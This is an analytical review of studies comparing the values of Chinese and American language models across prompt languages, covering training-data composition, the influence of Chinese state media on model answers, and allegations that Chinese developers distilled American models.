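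Sensitivity to language also varies from model to model. Xu and colleagues measured support for the twelve official Chinese values on a scale that runs up to 100, and published the scores in four languages:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
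| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

The Qwen models' scores varied by less than 5 points across prompt languages, Llama's by about 7 and those of the French model Mistral by 28. Llama's support was notably weak in Arabic. Qwen3-8B scored higher in English than in Chinese, so asking in Chinese doesn't necessarily make a Chinese model more supportive of China's official values.

### Cultural questionnaires do not produce a consistent Chinese profile

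The conclusion most at odds with premise 1 comes from *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, which claims that models reflect the values of the countries where they were built. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site. Each statement counted towards one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. A model that agreed with a statement received a score between −2 and +2, and one that disagreed received the opposite score. Models from the same four families assigned the scores, and human annotators checked a sample.

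The American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the Chinese models were more accepting of hierarchy. The American models also supported a shorter working year and a right to decide when to die, both of which the Chinese models rejected.

The main comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers. When one group agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, they get opposite scores, so a gap was almost inevitable. The size of the gap doesn't measure how often the groups disagreed. Its direction is more informative, and it matched the direction of the difference between Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

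The researchers also published each model's average over all the relevant statements. With the American models answering in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, these averages give the following picture, on the scale from −2 to +2:

| Dimension | American average | Chinese average | Gap between GPT and Llama | Gap between DeepSeek and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −.31 | −.24 | .42 | .39 |
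| Individualism | .25 | .13 | .20 | .00 |
| Achievement and success | −.46 | −.28 | .25 | .55 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −.30 | −.30 | .74 | .37 |
| Long-term orientation | .64 | .87 | .91 | .27 |
| Indulgence | −.16 | −.30 | .36 | .81 |

On every dimension, the two American models, GPT and Llama, differ more from each other than the American average does from the Chinese one. The largest gap between the averages is .23, and GPT and Llama differ by four times as much on that dimension. The direction of the gap still matches the human pattern on five dimensions, and there is practically no gap on uncertainty avoidance. A model's country of origin may therefore have a weak effect, but two models per country are too few to establish it.

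Qwen's scores fit the published scores for China well, but DeepSeek's do not. DeepSeek's acceptance of hierarchy was about as low as that of the American models, and its indulgence score was the highest of the four. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's developers may have had an international audience in mind. Another explanation they offer is that Qwen reflects the Confucian side of Chinese culture and DeepSeek the socialist, egalitarian side. The second explanation treats both high and low acceptance of hierarchy as Chinese, so no score on that dimension could count against the claim that Chinese models have Chinese values.

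The study found few significant differences between a model's answers in English and in Chinese, which seems to contradict Han and Liu. Averaging may be part of the reason. If asking in Chinese makes a model more favourable to one statement and less favourable to another, the two changes can cancel out in the average for the dimension, but both show up in Han and Liu's question-by-question comparison. The Chinese versions also came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

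Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1 the questionnaire of 40 short portraits that Huang, Qin and colleagues also used. All three models rated self-transcendence (benevolence and concern for all people and nature) highly. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great for these items as for items about openness to change. Segerer expected DeepSeek to favour self-transcendence even more than the others, as a collectivist model might, but found no significant difference.

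DeepSeek did rate self-enhancement (power and achievement) lower. The coefficient of −2.08 means that DeepSeek's odds of giving these items a higher rating, relative to its other ratings, were about 1/8 of the other models'. The 95 percent interval for this ratio runs from about 1/200 to 9/10, so the direction is moderately well supported, but the size is almost unknown.

Segerer suggests that this fits a collectivist culture, but also reports that DeepSeek's explanation for its low ratings was that an AI has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini's answer acknowledged much the same, but counted doing its job well as a kind of success and chose "a little like me". The two models may therefore have interpreted the question differently without valuing ambition differently. Developers can use post-training to shape whether a chatbot describes itself as having goals.

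These studies also used different reference populations, so they can't all provide the same evidence about the common skew. Segerer compared models only with each other, which can reveal an origin effect but can't show whether the models are closer to Americans or Chinese people. The debate study used published national scores, which are on a different scale from the models' scores, so the researchers had to stretch the models' scores to fit. Liu and colleagues' small 2024 study, which found Chinese models collectivist, is now mainly of historical interest.

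### Political writing separates the models more clearly

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had models write about politics instead of rating statements. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 36,000 prompts, which combined 100 typical requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report, with 60 political issues, three ways of framing each issue, and two languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text on a scale from entirely positive about the issue to entirely negative, or as a refusal. Its classifications agreed well with human ones on a sample of 500 texts.

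Half of the issues came from American news about China, and half came from Chinese news about the United States. The table shows the percentage of texts with a positive stance minus the percentage with a negative stance, worked out from Lim and Röttger's results:

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
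| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote much more favourably about the China issues in Chinese than in English, but the Chinese models shifted more. On these issues, the Chinese models were on average about 9 points more positive than the American ones in English and about 24 points more positive in Chinese. On US issues, the American models were more positive, by 13 points in English and 28 in Chinese. An English-only study would therefore find less than half the difference that a Chinese-language study finds.

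Models from the same country also differ widely. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 are 24 points apart on China issues in Chinese, a gap as large as the average gap between the countries. In most conditions, about half or more of every model's texts were neutral.

Lim and Röttger compared the effects of prompt language and model origin issue by issue, using the same divergence measure as Han and Liu. Language had a somewhat larger effect on average (0.0663, against 0.0559 for origin). It had the larger effect on Xi Jinping's approach to governance, China's handling of COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance. GPT-4o-mini, for example, wrote mostly neutral texts about Xi's governance in English but most often supportive ones in Chinese. Origin had the larger effect on some US issues, including economic policy and American influence in Latin America. On the treatment of Uyghurs, Tibet,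 censorship of entertainment and cyber-espionage, the Chinese models were more favourable or neutral and the American models more critical.

The US set includes some issues that are mainly about China, such as panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea. A positive text about pandas therefore counts as positive about a US issue, which may be why the American models wrote more positively about the US set in Chinese. Translation could also explain part of the language effect. The English phrase "foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation, while its literal Chinese translation is arguably more neutral. This issue was among those most affected by prompt language for three of the four models. These problems affect comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models in the same language, because every model gets the same wording.

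Lim and Röttger's study differs from the moral surveys in both its subject and the form of the answer, so it can't establish which one brings out the origin effect. The form of the answer certainly matters. Xu and colleagues had models respond to the same kind of dilemma in two ways, by rating their agreement with the option that upholds an official value and by choosing between the two options. In Chinese, Qwen3-8B scored 89.0 on the rating, but its average probability of choosing that option was only 62.6 percent. This 26-point drop is far larger than the 1.5-point gap between Qwen3-8B's and Llama's ratings. A survey that lets models agree with everything worthy can therefore miss differences that would appear if they had to choose.

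The subject is still the more likely explanation for the gap between countries. When Huang, Qin and colleagues had models choose among actions in response to ordinary personal problems, the Chinese and American models made almost the same choices. Settling the point would require a study in which models write freely about divorce or euthanasia in both languages.

### The limit: DeepSeek-R1 on politics in Chinese

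Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, looked for political bias where a user might not expect it. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, they turned each of 1,200 news stories into a general question without names, places or dates. A story about one factory's redundancies, for example, would become a question about the effects of corporate downsizing. They gave the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and used GPT-4o to flag answers containing Chinese state propaganda or anti-American sentiment.

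| Language | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

On propaganda, language again has a greater effect than origin. In simplified Chinese, 82 of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 answers were flagged, against 58 of the American model's 1,200. In English, the counts were one and two. State media in the Chinese part of the training data may be one reason for the effect of language. The difference between the models in simplified Chinese is only just statistically significant.

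The models differ much more clearly in anti-American sentiment, for which o3-mini-high had no flagged answers in any language. DeepSeek-R1's flagged answers were concentrated in questions about domestic politics and elections (24 percent in simplified Chinese) and international relations (16 percent), and it had none on lifestyle questions. The split between political and lifestyle questions is less clear for propaganda, since both models had flagged answers on 8 percent of the tourism questions in simplified Chinese.

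GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including slogans and the handling of dissent, and a score of 1 on any of them was enough to count as propaganda, which is a low threshold. A human annotator who checked a sample of DeepSeek-R1's answers agreed with four-fifths of the propaganda flags. GPT-4o could also have rated o3-mini-high more leniently because both are OpenAI models, although the annotator found no anti-American answers among the 30 checked from o3-mini-high.

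These questions are a mild test because they avoid the subjects that Chinese rules control most strictly. DeepSeek-R1 openly censors questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, according to the paper. A study of those subjects would find a difference much larger than a few percentage points, even in a model that may still rate divorce much as GPT does.

### What survives of premise 1

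On private and social morality, the evidence still supports premise 1 if it claims only that the models share a lean and that their country of origin has a small effect. In Haslett and colleagues' study, the language of the survey mattered several times as much as the country where the model was built. The later questionnaires don't overturn this, because the differences they find are inconsistent. Qwen looks Chinese on Hofstede's dimensions, but DeepSeek does not. DeepSeek plays down power and achievement, perhaps because it denies having ambitions, and Qwen supports freedom less strongly than Llama. If building a model in China gave it Chinese values, both companies' models should show the effect on the same questions and in the same direction.

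The models do show that pattern on politics. In both English and Chinese, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote more negatively than positively about the US issues, while GPT and Llama did the opposite. Both Chinese models were also more favourable to China than either American model in both languages. Premise 1 is therefore false for opinions about governments and their policies, and more clearly so in Chinese than in English.

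Trust in institutions and the meaning of democracy are harder to classify, because they are not matters of private morality and China's rules do not dictate every answer on them. The evidence is also thin. The models in Han and Liu's study disagreed most about free elections, while Haslett and colleagues did not ask about political regimes. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report, even when it was asked to predict their answers. Whether Chinese models also miss it is unknown, so premise 1 remains open on these subjects.

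## English text in the training data of Chinese models and its effect on values

English web text could explain the lean that Chinese and American models share on private morality. This explanation requires that Chinese developers train on a lot of English text (premise 2) and that models pick up the outlook of the people who wrote it (premise 3). The evidence on premise 2 is thin because developers disclose little about their data. The best experiment on premise 3 studies Chinese state media rather than English text, but it is relevant to both premises.

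### How much of the web is English

Common Crawl is an archive of web pages that a nonprofit foundation has been collecting since 2008, and many developers start from it when they build training data. The foundation uses software that can recognise 160 languages and tag each page with up to three of them (Common Crawl, 2018). *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) counted only the first tag on each page and found that English makes up 45.14 percent of the archive and Chinese 5.19 percent, or about 9 terabytes of English text and 1 of Chinese. English has a similar share of whole websites, at 49.5 percent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

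The Chinese share is tiny relative to the number of people online in China. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran et al., 2026) cites 2020 figures of 854 million internet users in China and 313 million in the United States.

Part of the shortfall in Chinese text comes from how Common Crawl's crawler works. For one crawl, it started from the home pages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and followed up to six links from each. A Chinese site that few sites abroad link to is presumably less likely to make that list. The crawler also requests English content from each site, so a site with English and Chinese versions will tend to return the English one. Much of what Chinese people write goes into apps such as WeChat, which outside crawlers mostly can't read. To try to correct the imbalance, the Common Crawl Foundation has been adding addresses of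 non-English pages to its starting points since October 2024 (Vaughan, 2025, *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*).

Even among websites hosted in China, 32.8 percent are in English and 66.8 percent in Chinese, according to W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use China as server location* (2026).

These shares describe the supply of text, which a developer can mix in any proportion. A Chinese company can run its own crawler, license books and newspapers, and discard more of the English text than the Chinese. But the supply limits how much of a very large training set can be Chinese. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 1 terabyte holds at most about 330 billion characters before the developer removes advertising, spam and duplicates. Later crawls add less new text than their size suggests because they revisit many of the same pages. It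 is therefore much easier to collect several trillion words of web text in English than in Chinese.

### What Chinese developers disclose

*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compiles what five Chinese developers disclose about pretraining data in their technical reports. Sizes are in trillions of tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model splits text into.

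| Model | Size | Sources | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18 | Public web documents, encyclopedias, books, code | "a significant portion" in English and Chinese |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 | Unclear | "multilingual coverage beyond English and Chinese" |
| InternLM3 | 4 | Web pages (mainly Common Crawl), papers, patents, books | Chinese and English web pages are 86.46% of the total |
| Yi-1.5 | 3.1 | Common Crawl (80%), encyclopedias, books, papers, code | English and Chinese |
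| Baichuan2 | 2.6 | Web pages, books, papers, code | Unclear |

Several of these entries come from the report on an earlier model in the same line because the newer report omits the information. DeepSeek discloses the least of the five, although people suspect it more than most of having absorbed American values. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, is not in the table. Its 2024 report on GLM-4 lists ten trillion tokens of training data, mostly in Chinese and English, with a small amount from 24 other languages.

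In the passages that Wang and colleagues collected, no developer gives the ratio of English to Chinese. InternLM gives a precise figure, but only for the two languages combined. That figure would fit a mixture in the proportions of Common Crawl, with English web pages making up about 77 percent of the training data and Chinese ones about 9 percent. It would also fit an even split, with each language at about 43 percent.

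### A similar pattern across 21 languages

Because the reports give so little information, Wang and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in the models' language skills, reasoning that a model's skill in a language reflects how much text in that language its developer chose to include. They tested six Chinese and four Western models of modest size (7 to 9 billion parameters) on 21 languages and language variants, though not every test covered every language.

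Their main measure uses 997 English sentences and professional translations of them. A model assigns a probability to each piece of a sentence, and the less probable it finds the pieces, the higher its total surprise (formally, the negative log-likelihood). For each translation they computed

information parity = surprise at the English sentence / surprise at the translation

If a model's surprise is 60 for an English sentence and 80 for the French version, its parity for French is 0.75. A model that handled both languages equally well would score about 1.

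The Chinese models' average parity correlated at 0.93 with the Western models' average, both for base models and after post-training. On a second test, multiple-choice questions about a short passage, the correlation was 0.98 for base models and 0.99 after post-training. Both groups did well in French and German and badly in Tibetan and Jingpho, which are minority languages spoken in China. The exception to this similarity was Mandarin, in which the Chinese models did better. Most models in each group could not identify a text as Uyghur.

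Wang and colleagues see two likely causes: shared training data and a wish to do well on the same international tests. DeepSeek, for example, evaluated R1 on ten benchmarks in English and three in Mandarin. Either cause would push a Chinese developer towards English text.

The correlation is much weaker evidence about the amount of English text, though. Information parity measures each language against English, so every model scores 1 for English, whatever share of its data is English. Raising the Chinese share from 5 to 50 percent would not change the correlation much either, because it would move the scores for Mandarin, and perhaps Cantonese, but leave the rest of the 18 languages in roughly the same order. That order probably reflects how much text exists in each language. *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (2024), which used earlier models, found that performance in a language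 rose with its number of speakers, in almost the same way for Chinese and international models. Models from any two companies that collect text from the open web would show that pattern, even if the companies had never used the same file.

DeepSeek made two of the six Chinese models in the sample by further training existing models, Qwen and Meta's Llama. Wang and colleagues left the Llama version out of their comparison of the two groups' scores because Llama is American.

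The study supports premise 2 by showing that Chinese developers have not built their models mainly for Chinese readers. Together with the developers' own statements, this makes it safe to say that Chinese models are trained on a great deal of English text. For the most important of these models, it is unknown whether English makes up the majority. The Chinese models' better Mandarin suggests that Chinese text made up a larger share of their training data than of Llama's. The study by itself has no bearing on values, because a model can read German well without sharing German attitudes to nuclear power.

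### A base model with an American accent

Values that come from pretraining should show most clearly in a base model. Johnson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 between June and October 2021, when it was still close to a base model. English made up 93 percent of its training data, which included 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese words.

Researchers gave GPT-3 short passages that take a clear moral position, mostly from outside the United States, and prompted it to summarise them. A good summary keeps the position of the original. When GPT-3 changed the position, the researchers checked whether the new one was typical of American opinion.

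| Passage | Summaries | Summaries with altered values | Example of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, which puts public safety above gun ownership | 6 | 1 | A warning that the law will end the right to self-defence |
| Simone de Beauvoir on men who want a woman to resist and then submit | 9 | 6 | A claim that women are attracted to dangerous men |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on Germany's duty to refugees | 20 | 10 | A call to limit immigration |

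The values in declarations by the United Nations and UNESCO remained more or less intact. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated by many countries is harder to distort.

The firearms summary is recognisably American, down to its advice to contact "your representatives". But it was one of six, and four of the others kept the law's position reasonably well. The researchers present their examples as illustrations, not a representative sample. The Merkel result is weaker evidence of American influence, since politicians in Germany were calling for limits on immigration at the time, and GPT-3 wrote its calls for limits in German. It may have learned them from German text. The researchers also had no second base model, trained mainly on another language, to compare with GPT-3. So the study shows that a model with almost no post-training can impose views that are absent from the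 text it is given, but only suggests that those views came from English data.

The direction of the changes fits poorly with the inheritance explanation. Gun rights, limits on immigration and a taste for dangerous men are American themes, but not liberal ones. The later models in the surveys are tolerant of homosexuality and divorce and put care above everything else. If GPT-3's summaries are representative of the values models learn from English text, something after pretraining must have pushed the later models towards tolerance. But summaries of political texts may draw on more combative writing than questions about divorce do, in which case the two sets of results don't conflict.

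### Asking in Spanish

Mohammad Atari, a psychologist then at Harvard, and his colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Its answers were most similar to those of people in Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports that the team later repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and the Western lean remained largely unchanged. Atari concludes that language alone does not explain the lean, and points to the make-up of the training data and to human feedback.

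This result rules out the simple explanation that models seem Western only because researchers question them in English. It is compatible with premise 3, because questioning a model in Spanish does not change the language of the text it was trained on. Spanish is also a weak test, because Spain is a Western country and much Spanish text is translated from English or covers the same news. Chinese is a harder test, and Haslett and colleagues did find some shift in that language.

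### Tracing Chinese state media into training data

The direct way to test premise 3 is to keep the model the same and change its training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) does this in one of its six linked studies. The paper examines whether text that the Chinese state writes or selects enters models' training data and changes their answers.

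They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training set drawn from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. The threshold is low because web pages also contain menus and advertisements, but people who compared the matched documents generally suspected copying.

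About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this writing reached the training set through other sites that reproduced it. The match rate was close to the average for documents about football or the weather, but ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions.

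OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked 20-word phrases distinctive of state media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced the rest. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. The models completed ordinary phrases from the Chinese web no more often, which suggests that state media are at least as well represented in their training data as common Chinese web text.

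### What the text does to a model

Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an American model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining with one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted articles; other articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and from the same dates; and a random sample of the remaining Chinese text in CulturaX. They then gave each version the same ordinary post-training in English. They asked the models 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and measured how often each one gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. A rate of 50 percent would mean no change.

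After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets also made the model more favourable, but less so. The difference is visible in the answers to a single question, whether China is an autocracy, after 64,000 documents:

| Further pretraining | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | China is autocratic |
| Random Chinese web text | China is autocratic, and the Communist Party leads it |
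| State-controlled news, not scripted | China is not autocratic, and its system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | China is a democracy |

All three sets were in Chinese, so language cannot explain the differences between them. The two sets of news matched in topic and date and differed only in how closely the government controlled the wording. This is the clearest evidence on the question behind premise 3. What a model learns from a text depends on who wrote it and why, and language matters mainly because it determines whose writing the model is trained on. The effect also persisted after post-training, which was in English and unrelated to China.

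The effect of the training was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese. It spread to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, in proportion to how many written characters each shares with simplified Chinese. The training also affected answers in English.

Llama 2 is small and old by current standards, and 64,000 extra documents added at the end of pretraining may have more influence than the same documents scattered among billions. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that they can't know how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

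### American models are kinder to Beijing in Chinese

If commercial models had absorbed state media in this way, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked American models questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, unlabelled and translated into the same language. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance.

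A language model then judged answers to a larger set of questions in the same way. It rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the larger gap. The pattern held for questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Neither prompt language produced clearly more favourable answers about the British and American governments, though several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

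Ordinary people writing in Chinese may simply think better of China than people writing in English do, which could explain these results without any state influence. To test the role of the state, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. If patriotism were the cause, models should be more favourable to almost every government in its own language than in English. Instead, the favourable slant appeared mostly where the press is less free. In the freest countries, the models were about as favourable in the local language as in English, or slightly less so. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to differ in many other ways, so press freedom may not be the cause. But this pattern, like the Llama experiment, is hard to explain by patriotism alone.

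The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing (2026), one of the *Nature* paper's co-authors, has since repeated the main studies with newer ones. Every current model he tested still gives more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the newer models have memorised far more state-media phrases than the older ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and the pro-government slant is −0.89.

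He also ranked nine current models by how favourable they are to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages, and in English it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". American models were evidently trained on Chinese state media too, so text from the open web is unlikely to be the whole reason for DeepSeek's lead. DeepSeek may train on a larger share of state media, and it also has to satisfy Chinese rules on political content.

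### From state media to divorce

The *Nature* studies support premise 3 in its general form, because they show that a model can acquire views from its training data that nobody chose to put there. They also show that American models have picked up a slant in favour of Beijing from Chinese web data, much as the inheritance explanation supposes that Chinese models picked up Western morals from English web data. Because developers in both countries draw on overlapping web data, the two groups of models could become alike without any developer intending it, and the values they shared would not be purely American.

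But political slogans and views on divorce reach a model differently. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a great deal of one kind of content, with very consistent wording, in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Chinese state media fit all of these conditions fairly well. English writing about divorce is abundant, but no central office sets its wording, and English is neither scarce nor confined to one country. The random Chinese web text in the Llama experiment is a closer comparison, and it also moved the model, though by less than state media did.

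The influence of state media was also strongest in Chinese, which is a problem for the idea that Chinese models get Western values from English text. If models mostly use what they learn in a language when answering in that language, those values should fade when someone asks in Chinese. Yet Chinese models keep most of their American lean when they answer the moral surveys in Chinese. English text may be so plentiful that it influences answers in every other language. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research that found that models trained mostly on English use it as an internal pivot, an intermediate language between question and answer. The values could also come from post-training, which may affect all languages at once.

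The size of the lean also gives some reason to doubt that English text is its source. Chinese models probably learn from a larger share of Chinese text than American models do, and if English text causes the lean, a smaller share of English should weaken it. In Haslett and colleagues' data, the lean was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. That might fit a mild difference in training data, but it would fit badly if GPT's data were over 90 percent English and Qwen's nearer half, unless the effect levels off once a model has been trained on a certain amount of English text. Nobody outside the companies knows the true shares, so this does not refute the explanation.

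### Not all English text is American, liberal or about people

English text comes from many countries. About 1.35 billion people spoke English in 2021, according to figures used by Johnson and colleagues, which is several times the population of the United States. In Atari's study, ChatGPT's closest neighbours were Germany and three English-speaking countries, none of them the United States. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) argues that the development of language models has a structural bias towards American English, based partly on an audit of six common pretraining sets, including Wikipedia and a cleaned version of Common Crawl. But that claim is about a variety of English, and spelling is a poor guide to an author's morals, since an engineer in Bangalore may write "color" and hold Indian views on marriage.

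English text isn't uniformly liberal. It includes sermons, gun forums and tabloids as well as advice columns, and a base model learns to continue all of them. It will probably condemn divorce when continuing a sermon on the subject and sympathize when continuing a self-help article. An assistant's survey ratings depend on which of these voices it adopts by default, and post-training does much to determine that. English text may therefore explain why a Chinese model can answer like a liberal American, but not why it does so by default.

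The era in which a text was written can matter as much as its language. Talkie, which was trained on nothing published after 1930, was the only model outside the self-expression half of *The Economist*'s map. This also supports premise 3, since training on the Victorian and Edwardian press rather than sites like Reddit went with very different values. However, Talkie will differ from the other models in other ways too.

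Finally, much of the English that a model reads has no view on anything. Programming languages borrow their keywords from English, and researchers all over the world publish in it. Suppose that a Chinese developer's training data is 65 percent English and 35 percent Chinese, in the following proportions:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Code and its documentation | 25 | 2 |
| Scientific papers and patents | 15 | 3 |
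| Everything else | 25 | 30 |

English makes up nearly two-thirds of this training set, but there is more Chinese than English in the category where people write about marriage, children and death. The figures are invented, but this mixture is quite plausible for a company that wants its model to be good at programming and to serve Chinese users. A developer could truthfully report that most of its data is English even if the model was trained on more Chinese than English text about the subjects in the moral surveys.

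For a given question, the share of English text that matters is its share of the documents on that question, which can be far from its overall share. For example, the search for state media in CulturaX found that state-coordinated text made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents but up to 24 percent of those on some political subjects. The developers' reports do not give the share of English text among documents on marriage or the end of life.

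Even without the missing figures, researchers could test whether English text explains the American lean. They could continue pretraining two copies of one small base model, one on English writing about family life and the other on Chinese writing about it, and then give both the 19 items on which Haslett and colleagues found the lean. Waight and colleagues have shown that the method works for politics with a few thousand documents. If the two copies rated divorce and homosexuality alike, English text would be a poor explanation of the lean. If their ratings differed in the way that those of American and Chinese respondents do, premise 3 would have the kind of support for private morality that it now has only for politics.

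## How far Chinese developers train on the output of American models

American values could also reach a Chinese model through text that American models wrote, if Chinese developers train on it (premise 4). Some developers have described doing so in published papers. Much less is certain about the best-known Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi line. American companies and agencies allege that the makers of these models collected answers from American models on a huge scale, but only the accusers can see most of the evidence.

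### Four practices called distillation

People use the word "distillation" for several practices, which would affect a model's values in different ways.

Most of the accusations concern answers that a developer collects for training through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to a model. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of American AI companies, calls distillation authorised when a company distils its own model or has a licence to distil someone else's. A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities. If the teacher would advise a quarrelling heir to see a lawyer 70 percent of the time and to talk to his brother 30 percent of the time, the student can learn both figures. An outsider sees only one reply at a time and has to ask repeatedly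 to estimate those percentages.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial" distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's output to help build another. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds the condition that the resulting model is for a foreign adversary (CNAS, 2026). The inheritance explanation does not depend on whether the use was authorised or whom the model is for. A thousand replies about bereavement would affect a student model in the same way whether its developer had licensed them or collected them through false accounts.

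Developers can also download conversations that ChatGPT users have made public. Some users posted theirs on the site ShareGPT, and researchers have released other collections. People ask ChatGPT about their marriages and their bosses as well as their code, so these sets probably contain more moral advice than the material in the accusations. Developers can use them without an account at an American company, so this use would not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records.

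A developer can also use an American model as a grader, without putting any of that model's prose in the training data. The American model scores the student's replies for reinforcement learning, or writes the rubric, the list of criteria for scoring them. Suppose the student writes four replies to a man who wants to break off contact with his father, and the grader gives the highest score to the one that stresses his right to decide. After many such cases, the student will tend to stress individual choice. A grader that only checks whether proofs are correct would pass on very little of its outlook.

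Finally, Chinese developers can train on American models' output when it appears in web data. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, the company denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages that included those models' answers.

### The accusations

Both of the leading accusers made detailed claims in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to the legal and policy journal Just Security. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with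 its model Claude. It listed the following:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; grading against rubrics; censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents; use and coordination of tools |

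DeepSeek, the company most often suspected of copying, accounts for less than 1 percent of the total. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax went through resellers that ran networks of false accounts. It attributes the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence" based on IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

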